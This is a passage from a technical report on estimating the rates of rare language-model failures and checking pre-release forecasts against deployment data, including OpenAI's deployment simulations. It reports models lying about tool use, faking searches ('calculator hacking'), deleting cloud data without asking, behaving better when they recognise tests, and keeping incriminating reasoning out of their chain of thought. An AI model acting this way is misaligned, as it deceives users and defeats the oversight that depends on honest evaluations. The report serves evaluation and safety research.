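$$\Pr(\hat{p} \ge cp) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

An unbiased estimate is at least 20 times too high in at most 5% of runs. If a team gets $\hat{p} = 10^{-6}$, it can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is at least $5 \times 10^{-8}$. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that would be at least 125 failures daily. With five independent runs, the chance that every estimate is at least $c$ times too high is at most $1/c^5$, so the team can get a tighter limit at the same confidence level by dividing the lowest estimate by about 1.8 instead of 20.

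There is no matching upper limit, because an unbiased estimator can return zero in almost every run. Suppose the true probability is $p$, and the estimator returns zero in 99% of runs and $100p$ in the other 1%. If a team does five runs, there is a 95% chance that all five will return zero and agree perfectly on the wrong answer. The team would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a nonzero estimate. Grosse and colleagues point out that, in practice, unbiased estimates of quantities that vary over many orders of magnitude are often far too low in almost every run and enormous in a few.

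An auditor can use a lower limit on $p$ to show that a model is dangerous, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs an upper limit.

Importance sampling can give an upper limit if the weights can't exceed some known maximum $W$. If $n$ samples from the proposal contain no failures, the proposal's failure rate is at most about $3/n$, so

$$p \lesssim \frac{3W}{n}.$$

But $W$ is at least 1, because the original distribution and the proposal both sum to 1, so this limit is never lower than the $3/n$ from naive sampling. With the blended proposal described earlier, which has a maximum weight of 1,024, the limit is 1,024 times higher. To get a lower limit, the team would have to show that every reply with the behaviour has a small weight, including replies nobody has thought of.

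Even the lower limit does not hold for biased methods. GA-AMLS is at best unbiased for the tail of the distribution it fits, which may differ from the tail of the model's own distribution. QLD's estimates for the rarest tokens on the four-layer model were so high that dividing them by 20 would typically still leave them far above the true probabilities.

### Bounds from both sides

Grosse and colleagues explain why upper limits are harder to establish than lower limits. Finding some of the probability is enough for a lower limit, but an upper limit requires showing that there isn't any more. Their method, bidirectional Monte Carlo, avoids this problem by using one exact sample of the event. For a language model, that sample is a failure drawn at random from all the model's failures, in proportion to how often each occurs.

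A simple version shows how this helps. As before, let $\pi(x)$ be the probability of a reply under the original model, $g(x)$ its probability under the proposal, and $c(x)$ the 0-or-1 label. Let $r$ be the share of the proposal's replies that show the behaviour, which is large enough to count. Averaged over exact failures,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c=1)}\left[\frac{g(x)}{\pi(x)}\right] = \sum_{x:\,c(x)=1} \frac{\pi(x)}{p} \cdot \frac{g(x)}{\pi(x)} = \frac{r}{p}.$$

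Dividing this ratio by $r$ gives an unbiased estimate of $1/p$. By Markov's inequality, this estimate is 20 or more times too high at most 5% of the time. Its reciprocal, which estimates $p$, is therefore 20 or more times too low at most 5% of the time, so multiplying the reciprocal by 20 gives a 95% upper limit on $p$.

Suppose the proposal covers only 1% of the model's failures, weighted by probability. Ordinary importance sampling will keep returning about $p/100$. But an exact sample of a failure has a 99% chance of being one the proposal hardly ever produces, in which case $g(x)/\pi(x)$ is close to zero and the upper limit rises sharply. If the proposal covers 90% of the failures, one exact sample will probably not reveal the gap, but the estimate is then only 10% too low.

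For long texts this single ratio is too noisy, so practical methods take many small steps. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to language models. Its sampler grows $K$ replies in parallel, one token at a time. A learned function, called a twist, predicts how likely each unfinished reply is to end in the behaviour, and the sampler copies the promising replies and drops others. The average log estimate from ordinary runs is a lower bound on $\log p$. For the upper bound, the sampler starts with an exact failure among the $K$ replies and keeps at least one copy of it at every step. The two bounds meet as $K$ grows, whatever the quality of the twist.

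The test used a small story-writing model that continued the words "Once upon a time, there was a". The event was a story that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Importance sampling that drew stories from the unmodified model generally found no such story, so its lower bound was useless. When the twists also guided the choice of each token, both bounds were tight with orders of magnitude fewer samples.

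Exact samples can also reveal a poor proposal that looks good on its own samples. In a related test, Zhao and colleagues weighted stories by their probability of being toxic and measured the divergence between each proposal and the true distribution, where lower is better. A proposal trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had the best score on its own samples, 0.98. On exact samples it scored 1.32, while two other methods scored 1.07 and 1.12. Effective sample size does not reflect this kind of mismatch because it uses only the proposal's samples.

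The obstacle is getting the exact sample. Zhao and colleagues obtained theirs by running the model until it wrote a toxic story, which could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. At $p = 10^{-12}$ it would take about a trillion. If the first failure comes at attempt $N$, that count alone gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/N$ on the probability. Two-sided bounds can therefore make an estimate more precise when the event is rare but findable, but they don't let a team check rarer events. A failure from red-teaming or a steered model can't replace the exact sample. Grosse and colleagues warn that with approximate samples the supposed upper limit can fall below the truth, because the search may have missed an important region.

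A team can get an exact sample of an extremely rare event, without having to search for one, by generating the sample first and choosing the event afterwards. Grosse and colleagues generate data from their statistical model, so they already know a set of hidden values that produced it. With a language model, a team can generate a text and define the event as "the text ends in these ten tokens". The event's probability might be $10^{-20}$, but the team already has the text as an exact sample. Zhao and colleagues use this approach for infilling, where the method has to write a passage that leads to a given ending. Their contrastive method had a divergence of 8.87 on this task, compared with 1.07 on toxic stories. Choosing the event afterwards allows tests at almost any rarity, but the team can't choose a dangerous behaviour in advance, and accuracy on arbitrary endings may be weak evidence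 of accuracy on harmful replies.

### From one in a million to one in a trillion

Usually, then, the team can check an estimator only at probabilities high enough to measure by counting occurrences. If the estimator is accurate at $10^{-6}$, the team still needs a reason to expect it to be accurate at $10^{-12}$ before trusting it there.

The best reason to trust such an estimate would be a theorem about the method's error. Suppose the event is that a standard normal variable exceeds some threshold, and importance sampling draws from a normal distribution centred on that threshold. A relative error of 10% takes about 540 samples at $p = 10^{-6}$ and about 810 at $10^{-12}$, whereas naive sampling would need 100 million and 100 trillion respectively. Making the event a million times rarer takes only 50% more samples because the formula for the tail is known exactly. Nobody has a comparable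 formula for harmful replies. The theorem about random networks described earlier covers average error over random weights, so it doesn't establish how well the method works on one trained model.

Without a theorem, the team might look for a regular pattern in past errors. Suppose its estimates are on average 2 times too high at $10^{-4}$, 4 times at $10^{-5}$ and 8 times at $10^{-6}$. If the error keeps doubling, it will reach a factor of 512 at $10^{-12}$, and the estimator will return about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. The pattern corresponds to

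$$\log_{10}\hat{p} = 0.70\log_{10}p - 0.90,$$

which the team can solve for $p$ to correct the estimate.

The correction is much less certain than it looks. If the team tested 25 behaviours at each level and the errors scatter by a factor of three (0.5 in $\log_{10}$ units), the average error at each level has a standard error of 0.1. But the fitted line has a standard error of 0.5 at $10^{-12}$, which is seven orders of magnitude from the middle of the tested range. Combining this in quadrature with the scatter of the new estimate gives 0.7, and dividing by the slope of 0.70 gives 1.0. One standard error is a factor of ten in $p$, so the 95% interval extends about a hundredfold in each direction.

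That calculation assumes that the error keeps doubling with each step below $10^{-6}$. If it tripled instead, the same estimate of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ would mean that $p$ was about $10^{-14}$.

Real estimators do show such trends. On the four-layer model, QLD's typical overestimate, calculated from its losses as before, rises from a factor of about 46 for the most common group of targets to 2,500 for the rarest, with factors of 350, 590 and 1,400 in between. Continuing the trend to $10^{-12}$ gives a factor of roughly 200,000. Parulekar and Liu found no such trend for GA-AMLS on this model, where its symmetric losses for the same groups were 31, 20, 12, 16 and 19. These results are better, but they cover only four factors of ten and don't rule out a change over the next three.

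Knowing why an estimator makes errors would provide firmer grounds for extrapolating them. In multilevel splitting with 40% of samples surviving each stage, reaching $10^{-6}$ takes about 15 stages and reaching $10^{-12}$ takes about 30. If every stage underestimates its survival rate by 10%, the final estimate is 4.9 times too low at $10^{-6}$ and 24 times too low at $10^{-12}$, because doubling the number of stages squares the error factor. This explains why errors might follow a straight line on a log scale. If the fitted distribution becomes less accurate further out, or a different kind of failure takes over, the bias per stage will change and the line will no longer apply.

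Settings chosen using common events may not suit rare ones. Wu and Hilton think that tuning their importance sampling methods on more tokens, and rarer ones, would probably have improved the results moderately.

### Estimating from the mechanism

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their research, wants to derive the estimate from how the model works. It starts from the presumption of independence, which means treating parts of a calculation as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, and then revising the estimate.

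Suppose a model misbehaves only when twelve internal checks all pass, and each passes on one input in ten. A team that assumes the checks are independent would estimate $\hat{p} = 10^{-12}$. It can measure each rate to within 10% with 900 samples, without any search or tail extrapolation, and the product then has a relative error of about 35%. But if the checks are related, and each one after the first passes half the time when all those before it have passed, the true probability is $0.1 \times 0.5^{11}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is about 50 million times the estimate.

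The same 900 samples would probably reveal that relation, since pairs of checks would pass together about five times as often as expected. Other relations would not show up in the samples. If the twelfth check passes on a tenth of ordinary inputs but always passes when the other eleven do, the true probability is $10^{-11}$, ten times the estimate. The team would need to sample an input on which the other eleven all pass to see this, and only one input in 100 billion does that. An estimator that uses the model's weights might detect the relation, which is a large part of the case for using such estimators.

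Wu and Hilton give another reason for wanting estimates that don't search for failures. If the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's weights, developers could train the model to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. A mechanistic estimate could let developers reduce the probability of failures that nobody can find. But training could also lower the estimate without lowering the true probability. In the twelve-check example, training could make each check pass less often but make all twelve pass together more often, so the product of their pass rates would fall while the true probability rose.

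The group's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. In its basic form, it holds that for any kind of network there is a mechanistic method that, given suitable advice about the particular network, estimates the average output at least as accurately as naive sampling with the same computation. This is a very low standard for rare events. With 65,536 samples and $p = 10^{-12}$, naive sampling has a mean squared error of $p/n$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{-17}$. Always answering zero has a squared error of $10^{-24}$, which is about 15 million times smaller, and requires no understanding of the network. The principle is useful here only in the broader version described earlier, which covers every estimation procedure, including well-designed splitting and importance sampling.

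There is still little evidence for that version. Cumulant propagation did well on rare events in wide random networks, but nobody has published a comparable result for a trained language model. Wu and Hilton call QLD an early proof of concept for estimates based on presumed independence, despite its plateau. More importantly, a mechanistic estimate has no sampling error. It can return the same number every time, and there is no general way to tell whether it leaves out an important relation.

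A team can test some claims in a mechanistic account using events that are common enough to observe. In the twelve-check example, the team could set the activations so that eleven checks pass and count how often the twelfth also passes. If the account is right, the twelfth will pass about one time in ten, and a few hundred runs are enough to test this. The test would reveal the hidden relation between the checks, provided that the model processes the altered activations as it would those from a real input on which all eleven pass.

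## Forecasts made before release against rates measured after it

Once a model is in public use, its developer can compare forecasts made beforehand with counts from real traffic. In an unusually thorough test of this kind, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, then measured the rates in real conversations.

### How the simulation works

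The forecasts come from deployment simulation, which has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
4. Fix a grader for each category, count the replies it flags, and record the rate as $\hat{p}$.
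5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The estimator is naive sampling. Each draw combines a random conversation with a random reply, so $\hat{p}$ estimates the average elicitation probability across all traffic. The comparison tests whether the simulated replies resemble the ones users will get.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Eleven of the categories cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as lying about the results of a web search. One of these nine is for reasoning that mentions being tested. GPT-5 Thinking graded the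 replies.

The sample leaves out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. The forecast and the later measurement both exclude this traffic, so close agreement between them doesn't show how accurate the forecast is for it.

### What was fixed in advance

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The main forecasts were therefore blinded, but the team didn't finish them before release.

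The forecasts were compared with two baselines. One assumes each rate will be the same as the previous model's. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. For each of nine disallowed-content categories, this second baseline fits a line relating three earlier models' scores on the test set to their rates in real use, then uses the line to predict GPT-5.4's rate.

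After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes that both favoured the simulation. They had miscalculated the challenging-prompts estimates, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The table shows the results at each stage, scored by binomial likelihood.

| Forecasts | Categories won against previous rates | $p$-value | Categories won against challenging prompts | $p$-value |
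|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, blinded | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The $p$-values (which are unrelated to the true probability $p$) come from a sign-flip test. If two forecasters are equally good, the difference between their scores in any category is equally likely to favour either one. Nine categories give 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of these favour the simulation at least as much as the observed result does, which gives a $p$-value of $24/512 = 0.047$.

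The simulation showed no overall gain over assuming that nothing would change. Its gain over challenging prompts was narrow, and Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before the release didn't clearly beat either baseline.

The challenging-prompts baseline was also weak in some categories. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent crime, so the fitted line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 11.4. Non-violent crime, sexual content and extremism together account for nearly all of the simulation's advantage.

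### How close the forecasts came

The forecasts and measured rates correlate at 0.91 on a log scale across 60 combinations of category and model, 40 of which come from retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in replies per 100,000.

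| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most accurate forecast was that lying about tools would become three times as common, which it did. The least accurate was 21 times too low. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

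The forecasts also tended to be too low, which is the dangerous direction. Five of the 20 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were underestimates. The measured rates were on average about 1.5 times the forecasts (geometric mean).

How the simulation compares with the previous model's rates depends largely on one category, calculator hacking. Measured by root-mean-square error in log space, which scores forecasts by ratio, the simulation is typically off by a factor of 2.4 and the previous rates by 2.1. Excluding calculator hacking lowers the simulation's factor to 1.7 and leaves the previous rates' at 2.1. Dropping the worst category after seeing the results isn't a fair test, but it shows that the simulation's forecasts were useful for most categories and very poor for calculator hacking.

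### A high correlation with poor forecasts of change

The forecasts could reach a correlation of 0.91 and still fail to beat last year's numbers because the categories differ so much from one another. The measured rates for GPT-5.4 run from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000, a factor of about 150, while most categories changed by less than a factor of two between models. Anyone who knows that fabricated facts are common and extremist content is rare will get a high correlation without knowing anything about the new model.

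In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the measured rates across the 20 categories, on a log scale. The rates for GPT-5.2, used as forecasts without any simulation, have a correlation of 0.87.

A more demanding test correlates the forecast change in each category with the actual change. The correlation is 0.39, or 0.73 when calculator hacking is excluded. Both figures are slightly inflated because the forecast and actual changes are measured from the same GPT-5.2 rate. If that rate is too high by chance, both will appear to show a fall.

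Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation predicted the direction in which rates changed. For disallowed content across three releases, the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and the baseline of challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the baseline's six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the baseline predicted no change. Across all tracked categories, the simulation was right for 84% of large changes. For the 14 smaller changes in disallowed content, the simulation was right 8 times and the baseline 9 times, about what guessing would achieve.

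The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast that simply reused the previous model's rates in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. This split is partly circular, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second. Nobody knows before release which categories will change, so a developer can't use the simulation only where it does well. A developer could still treat a large forecast change as a reason to investigate.

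### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running a further simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 regenerated replies in its own real conversations. If $\hat{p}_{\text{same}}$ is the rate in that simulation, then

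$$\frac{\hat{p}}{p} = \frac{\hat{p}}{\hat{p}_{\text{same}}} \times \frac{\hat{p}_{\text{same}}}{p}.$$

The first factor measures the shift in conversations, because it compares the same model in the same environment on old and new conversations. The second measures the mismatch in the environment, because it compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of traffic. The two can cancel, so if the shift makes a forecast three times too high and the mismatch makes it three times too low, the forecast will look perfect.

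The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone must have made the calculator hacking forecast at least eight times too low.

It makes sense that the environment mattered more, because the old conversations ended in January, the new ones came from March, and most people were probably still asking for the same sorts of things. But the team didn't generate the simulated replies with the software that serves ChatGPT. They suspect this was the main source of the mismatch and say they have since fixed it. Tools are also hard to simulate, because the result of a web search or a file edit depends on things outside the conversation. Calculator hacking consists entirely of misusing a tool, so a small difference in how the browser works could greatly change its rate.

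The shift in conversations isn't negligible, though. In the median category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

A developer can measure the environment's effect before release by simulating the current model on its own traffic. For harassment, a simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 per 100,000 when the real rate was 56.0. If the environment lowered GPT-5.4's rate by the same proportion, correcting for it raises the forecast from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the measured 63.4. Applying the same correction to all nine categories with published figures lowers the typical error only slightly, from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4. The correction also assumes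 that the environment affects both models equally, which is doubtful if the new model uses its tools differently.

### Simulating agents

The environment is harder to reproduce when the model is an agent that edits files and runs commands. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

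The test of realism was whether a judge based on GPT-5.4 could tell a real ending from a simulated ending to the same task. At first the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Once the tool simulator had the original transcript, a copy of the code from the same date, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the share rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this environment, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in real use.

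OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, contains something close to a test of such a forecast. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI says monitoring of real use inside the company showed increases of similar size. However, some of the simulated tasks came from staff using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast wasn't based only on the old model's traffic.

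### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it detects a test, forecasts based on simulated conversations will be too low. Suppose the model detects that a fraction $a$ of the simulated conversations are tests and never misbehaves in those. If detection is independent of how risky a conversation is, the measured rate will be $(1-a)p$, where $p$ is the true rate. At $a = 5\%$ the forecast is only 5% too low, but at $a = 99\%$ it is a hundredth of the true rate.

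To measure recognition, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each of GPT-5.2's transcripts came from real use or a test. They also had a monitor search the chain of thought for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored).

| Transcripts | Judged to be a test | Says it is being tested for alignment | Metagaming |
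|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The simulation is far closer to real use than the traditional tests. Much of the difference comes from format, since an exam question or a request for a file called `solution.py` is an obvious sign of a test. The real conversations mistaken for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

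A forecast of rare behaviour can be seriously biased even when the average recognition rates are similar. Suppose all of a model's misbehaviour occurs in a type of conversation that makes up one in 1,000, and the model recognises 90% of these conversations as tests when they are simulated but none when they are real. The forecast will be ten times too low, yet the overall recognition rate will rise by only 0.09 percentage points, less than the gap between 5.38% and 5.12%. Comparing recognition rates among the conversations where the model is most likely to misbehave would be more informative.

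Newer models may recognise simulations more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 Codex tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol in the same simulation and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Some of this gap may reflect a general tendency in Astra to show such awareness rather than flaws in the simulation. Measuring how often Astra shows it in real Codex traffic would help separate these explanations.

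OpenAI gives some reasons not to dismiss the comparison. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model showed signs of awareness. A judge choosing between real and simulated endings picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers this a better measure of the problem because the original traffic came from a mix of models. It also reports nearly identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated traffic.

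These checks can't detect cases where the model recognises the simulation without writing that down. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The judge's choices show whether a different model can spot the simulation, not whether Astra can. Apollo Research took a stricter view of similar evidence from its own tests of Astra. According to the AI news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests gave little evidence about the model's alignment because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

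### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection dating from 2023 and 2024. Averaged over GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and were right 63.9% of the time.

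*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude). Ranking the models within each category removes the advantage of knowing which categories are common. The average rank correlation was 0.57, so the old conversations contain information about differences between models. The conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one, although the behaviour didn't exist when people wrote them.

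Forecasts based on WildChat are least accurate for behaviour that involves tools or long tasks. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. About two-thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the model had little opportunity to claim work it hadn't done.

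Outsiders also can't usually read the chain of thought, which the graders use to judge misaligned behaviour. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error in the misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The increase was concentrated in concealed uncertainty, where errors became about three times larger. This is expected, because a confident answer alone doesn't show whether the model was uncertain.

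Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This doesn't validate either ranking as a forecast, because no real rates were available for other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may simply reflect general model quality.

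### When the measurement changes

Checking a forecast against the rate after release depends on measuring the same thing both times. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts in April and warned that the method was experimental and sometimes had significant biases. In July, OpenAI said it couldn't fairly check those forecasts because it had changed the simulation so much that the new measurements weren't comparable.

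Most of the apparent fall in harassment between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol must come from changes in measurement. The forecast fell by 85%, from 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 in April to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it simulated both models with the July version of its simulation. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi similarly complains that changes of method make many results in the July card impossible to compare with earlier ones.

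A developer can improve its simulation and still test its published forecast if it keeps the old graders and runs them once more on the new model's traffic. Running the improved simulation on the old model is also useful, but the result is retrospective and does not test the published forecast.

The July card reports how well the new version reproduces GPT-5.5's real traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Sampling noise could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not several of those for misaligned behaviour. The simulation used GPT-5.5's own conversations, so these figures measure only errors from the environment.

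### How rare the tested behaviours were

Of the 20 rates measured for GPT-5.4, 15 are between 1 and 100 per 100,000 replies, and the other five are higher. The test covers values of $p$ from about $10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-3}$. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at or above about 3 per 100,000 replies, and their audit of real conversations found none. This result is similarly limited, because it depends on the audit catching any new kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. Their evidence that the audit can do this is one retrospective success with calculator hacking, which was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1.

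The method would probably miss much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing even one case.

They suggest using importance sampling to draw risky conversations more often. A developer could also apply an estimator for single prompts, such as the one from Angell and colleagues, to the riskiest conversations in the sample. Both approaches would miss failures that depend on a new tool or feature, because the old conversations contain no requests that use it.

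## How much deployment evidence confirms or refutes a small forecast

Real traffic may eventually contain the rare failures that a simulation misses, and the developer can then compare their number with the forecast. Suppose the forecast is $\hat{p} = 10^{-7}$ and the model has had ten million conversations. If incidents are independent, their number $K$ in $N$ conversations very nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda = Np$:

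$$\Pr(K = k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

If the forecast is right, the expected number of incidents is $\lambda = 1$ and there is a 37% chance of seeing none. If the true probability is three times higher, $\lambda = 3$ and the chance is still 5%. Seeing no incidents is about seven times more likely if the forecast is right than if it is three times too low. But that result also fits any smaller probability, so it can't rule out that the forecast is too high.

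Ten million conversations are enough to distinguish a rate of $10^{-7}$ per conversation from one of $10^{-6}$. Three or fewer incidents occur 98% of the time at $10^{-7}$ and 1% of the time at $10^{-6}$. Smaller errors take more traffic to detect. The table shows roughly how much traffic a team needs to have at most a 5% chance of rejecting a correct forecast and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that is too low by the given factor.

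| Forecast too low by a factor of | Conversations needed at $\hat{p} = 10^{-7}$ | Expected incidents if the forecast is right | Reject the forecast at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 million | 0.63 | 3 or more |
| 3 | 53 million | 5.3 | 10 or more |
| 2 | 157 million | 15.7 | 23 or more |

A single incident can refute a much smaller forecast. At $\hat{p} = 10^{-12}$, the chance of at least one incident in ten million conversations is about 1 in 100,000. By the $3/n$ rule, supporting that forecast would take about three trillion conversations without an incident.

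At 2.5 billion messages a day, ChatGPT would supply 157 million in an hour and a half, so the limit is usually how many conversations the developer can grade. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4. If the forecast were $10^{-7}$ and the true rate ten times higher, there would still be a 50% chance of finding no instances of the behaviour in a sample that size.

### What failure-free operation can show

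Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour for civil airliners. They assume a constant failure rate and ask what an observer should believe after $t_0$ hours without a failure. The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

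$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^a,$$

where $a$ and $b$ describe what the observer believed before the test. For an observer who starts out completely ignorant, they reduce this to $t_0/(t_0 + t)$. The chance of getting through another $t_0$ hours is then one half, so an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion already completed. If the tester needs a median of a million hours to failure and can run the system for only a thousand, nearly all the confidence has to come from beliefs held before the test.

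In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the waiting time for a system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one. They also considered whether a program's debugging history could shorten the wait. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

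Chatbots avoid part of this problem because so many copies run at once. Three billion messages without a failure, a little over a day of ChatGPT traffic, would put a 95% upper limit of $10^{-9}$ on the failure probability per message. But somebody would have to grade all three billion messages correctly, and the result would apply only to that day's model and traffic.

### Pooling rare categories

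A single category with one expected incident provides little evidence about its forecast, but a team can pool many such categories. The sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, and its mean is the sum of their means. If a team forecasts one incident in each of 20 categories, it expects 20 in total, which is enough to detect that the forecasts are typically half the true rates. The pooled count tests the forecasting method as a whole but provides little evidence about any one category.

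Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total. Suppose ten categories have a true mean of 0.1 incidents and the other ten have a true mean of 1.9. The expected total is still 20, although half the forecasts are ten times too high. To look for this, the team can calculate

$$\sum_i \frac{(K_i - \lambda_i)^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the forecast count for category $i$. If every forecast is right, this averages 20 with a standard deviation of 7.7. In the example it averages about 36, so the test would detect the errors only about half the time.

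Common categories can also dominate a pooled test. When Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with the previous model's rates, three of the 20 categories accounted for about 81% of the total absolute difference in scores. These were fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking, all with measured rates above 30 per 100,000. The result therefore provides very little evidence about the rarest categories. To test those, a team should pool them separately, choosing the group by forecast rate before looking at the counts.

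Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour takes more data, because the team has to find each kind separately. Williams and colleagues allowed for up to ten unknown kinds and a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves a 0.5% chance of missing each one. Their audit requires ten examples of a kind, and a kind needs an expected count of 20 to have a 99.5% chance of producing that many. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives their detection limit of $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$.

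### One cause, many incidents

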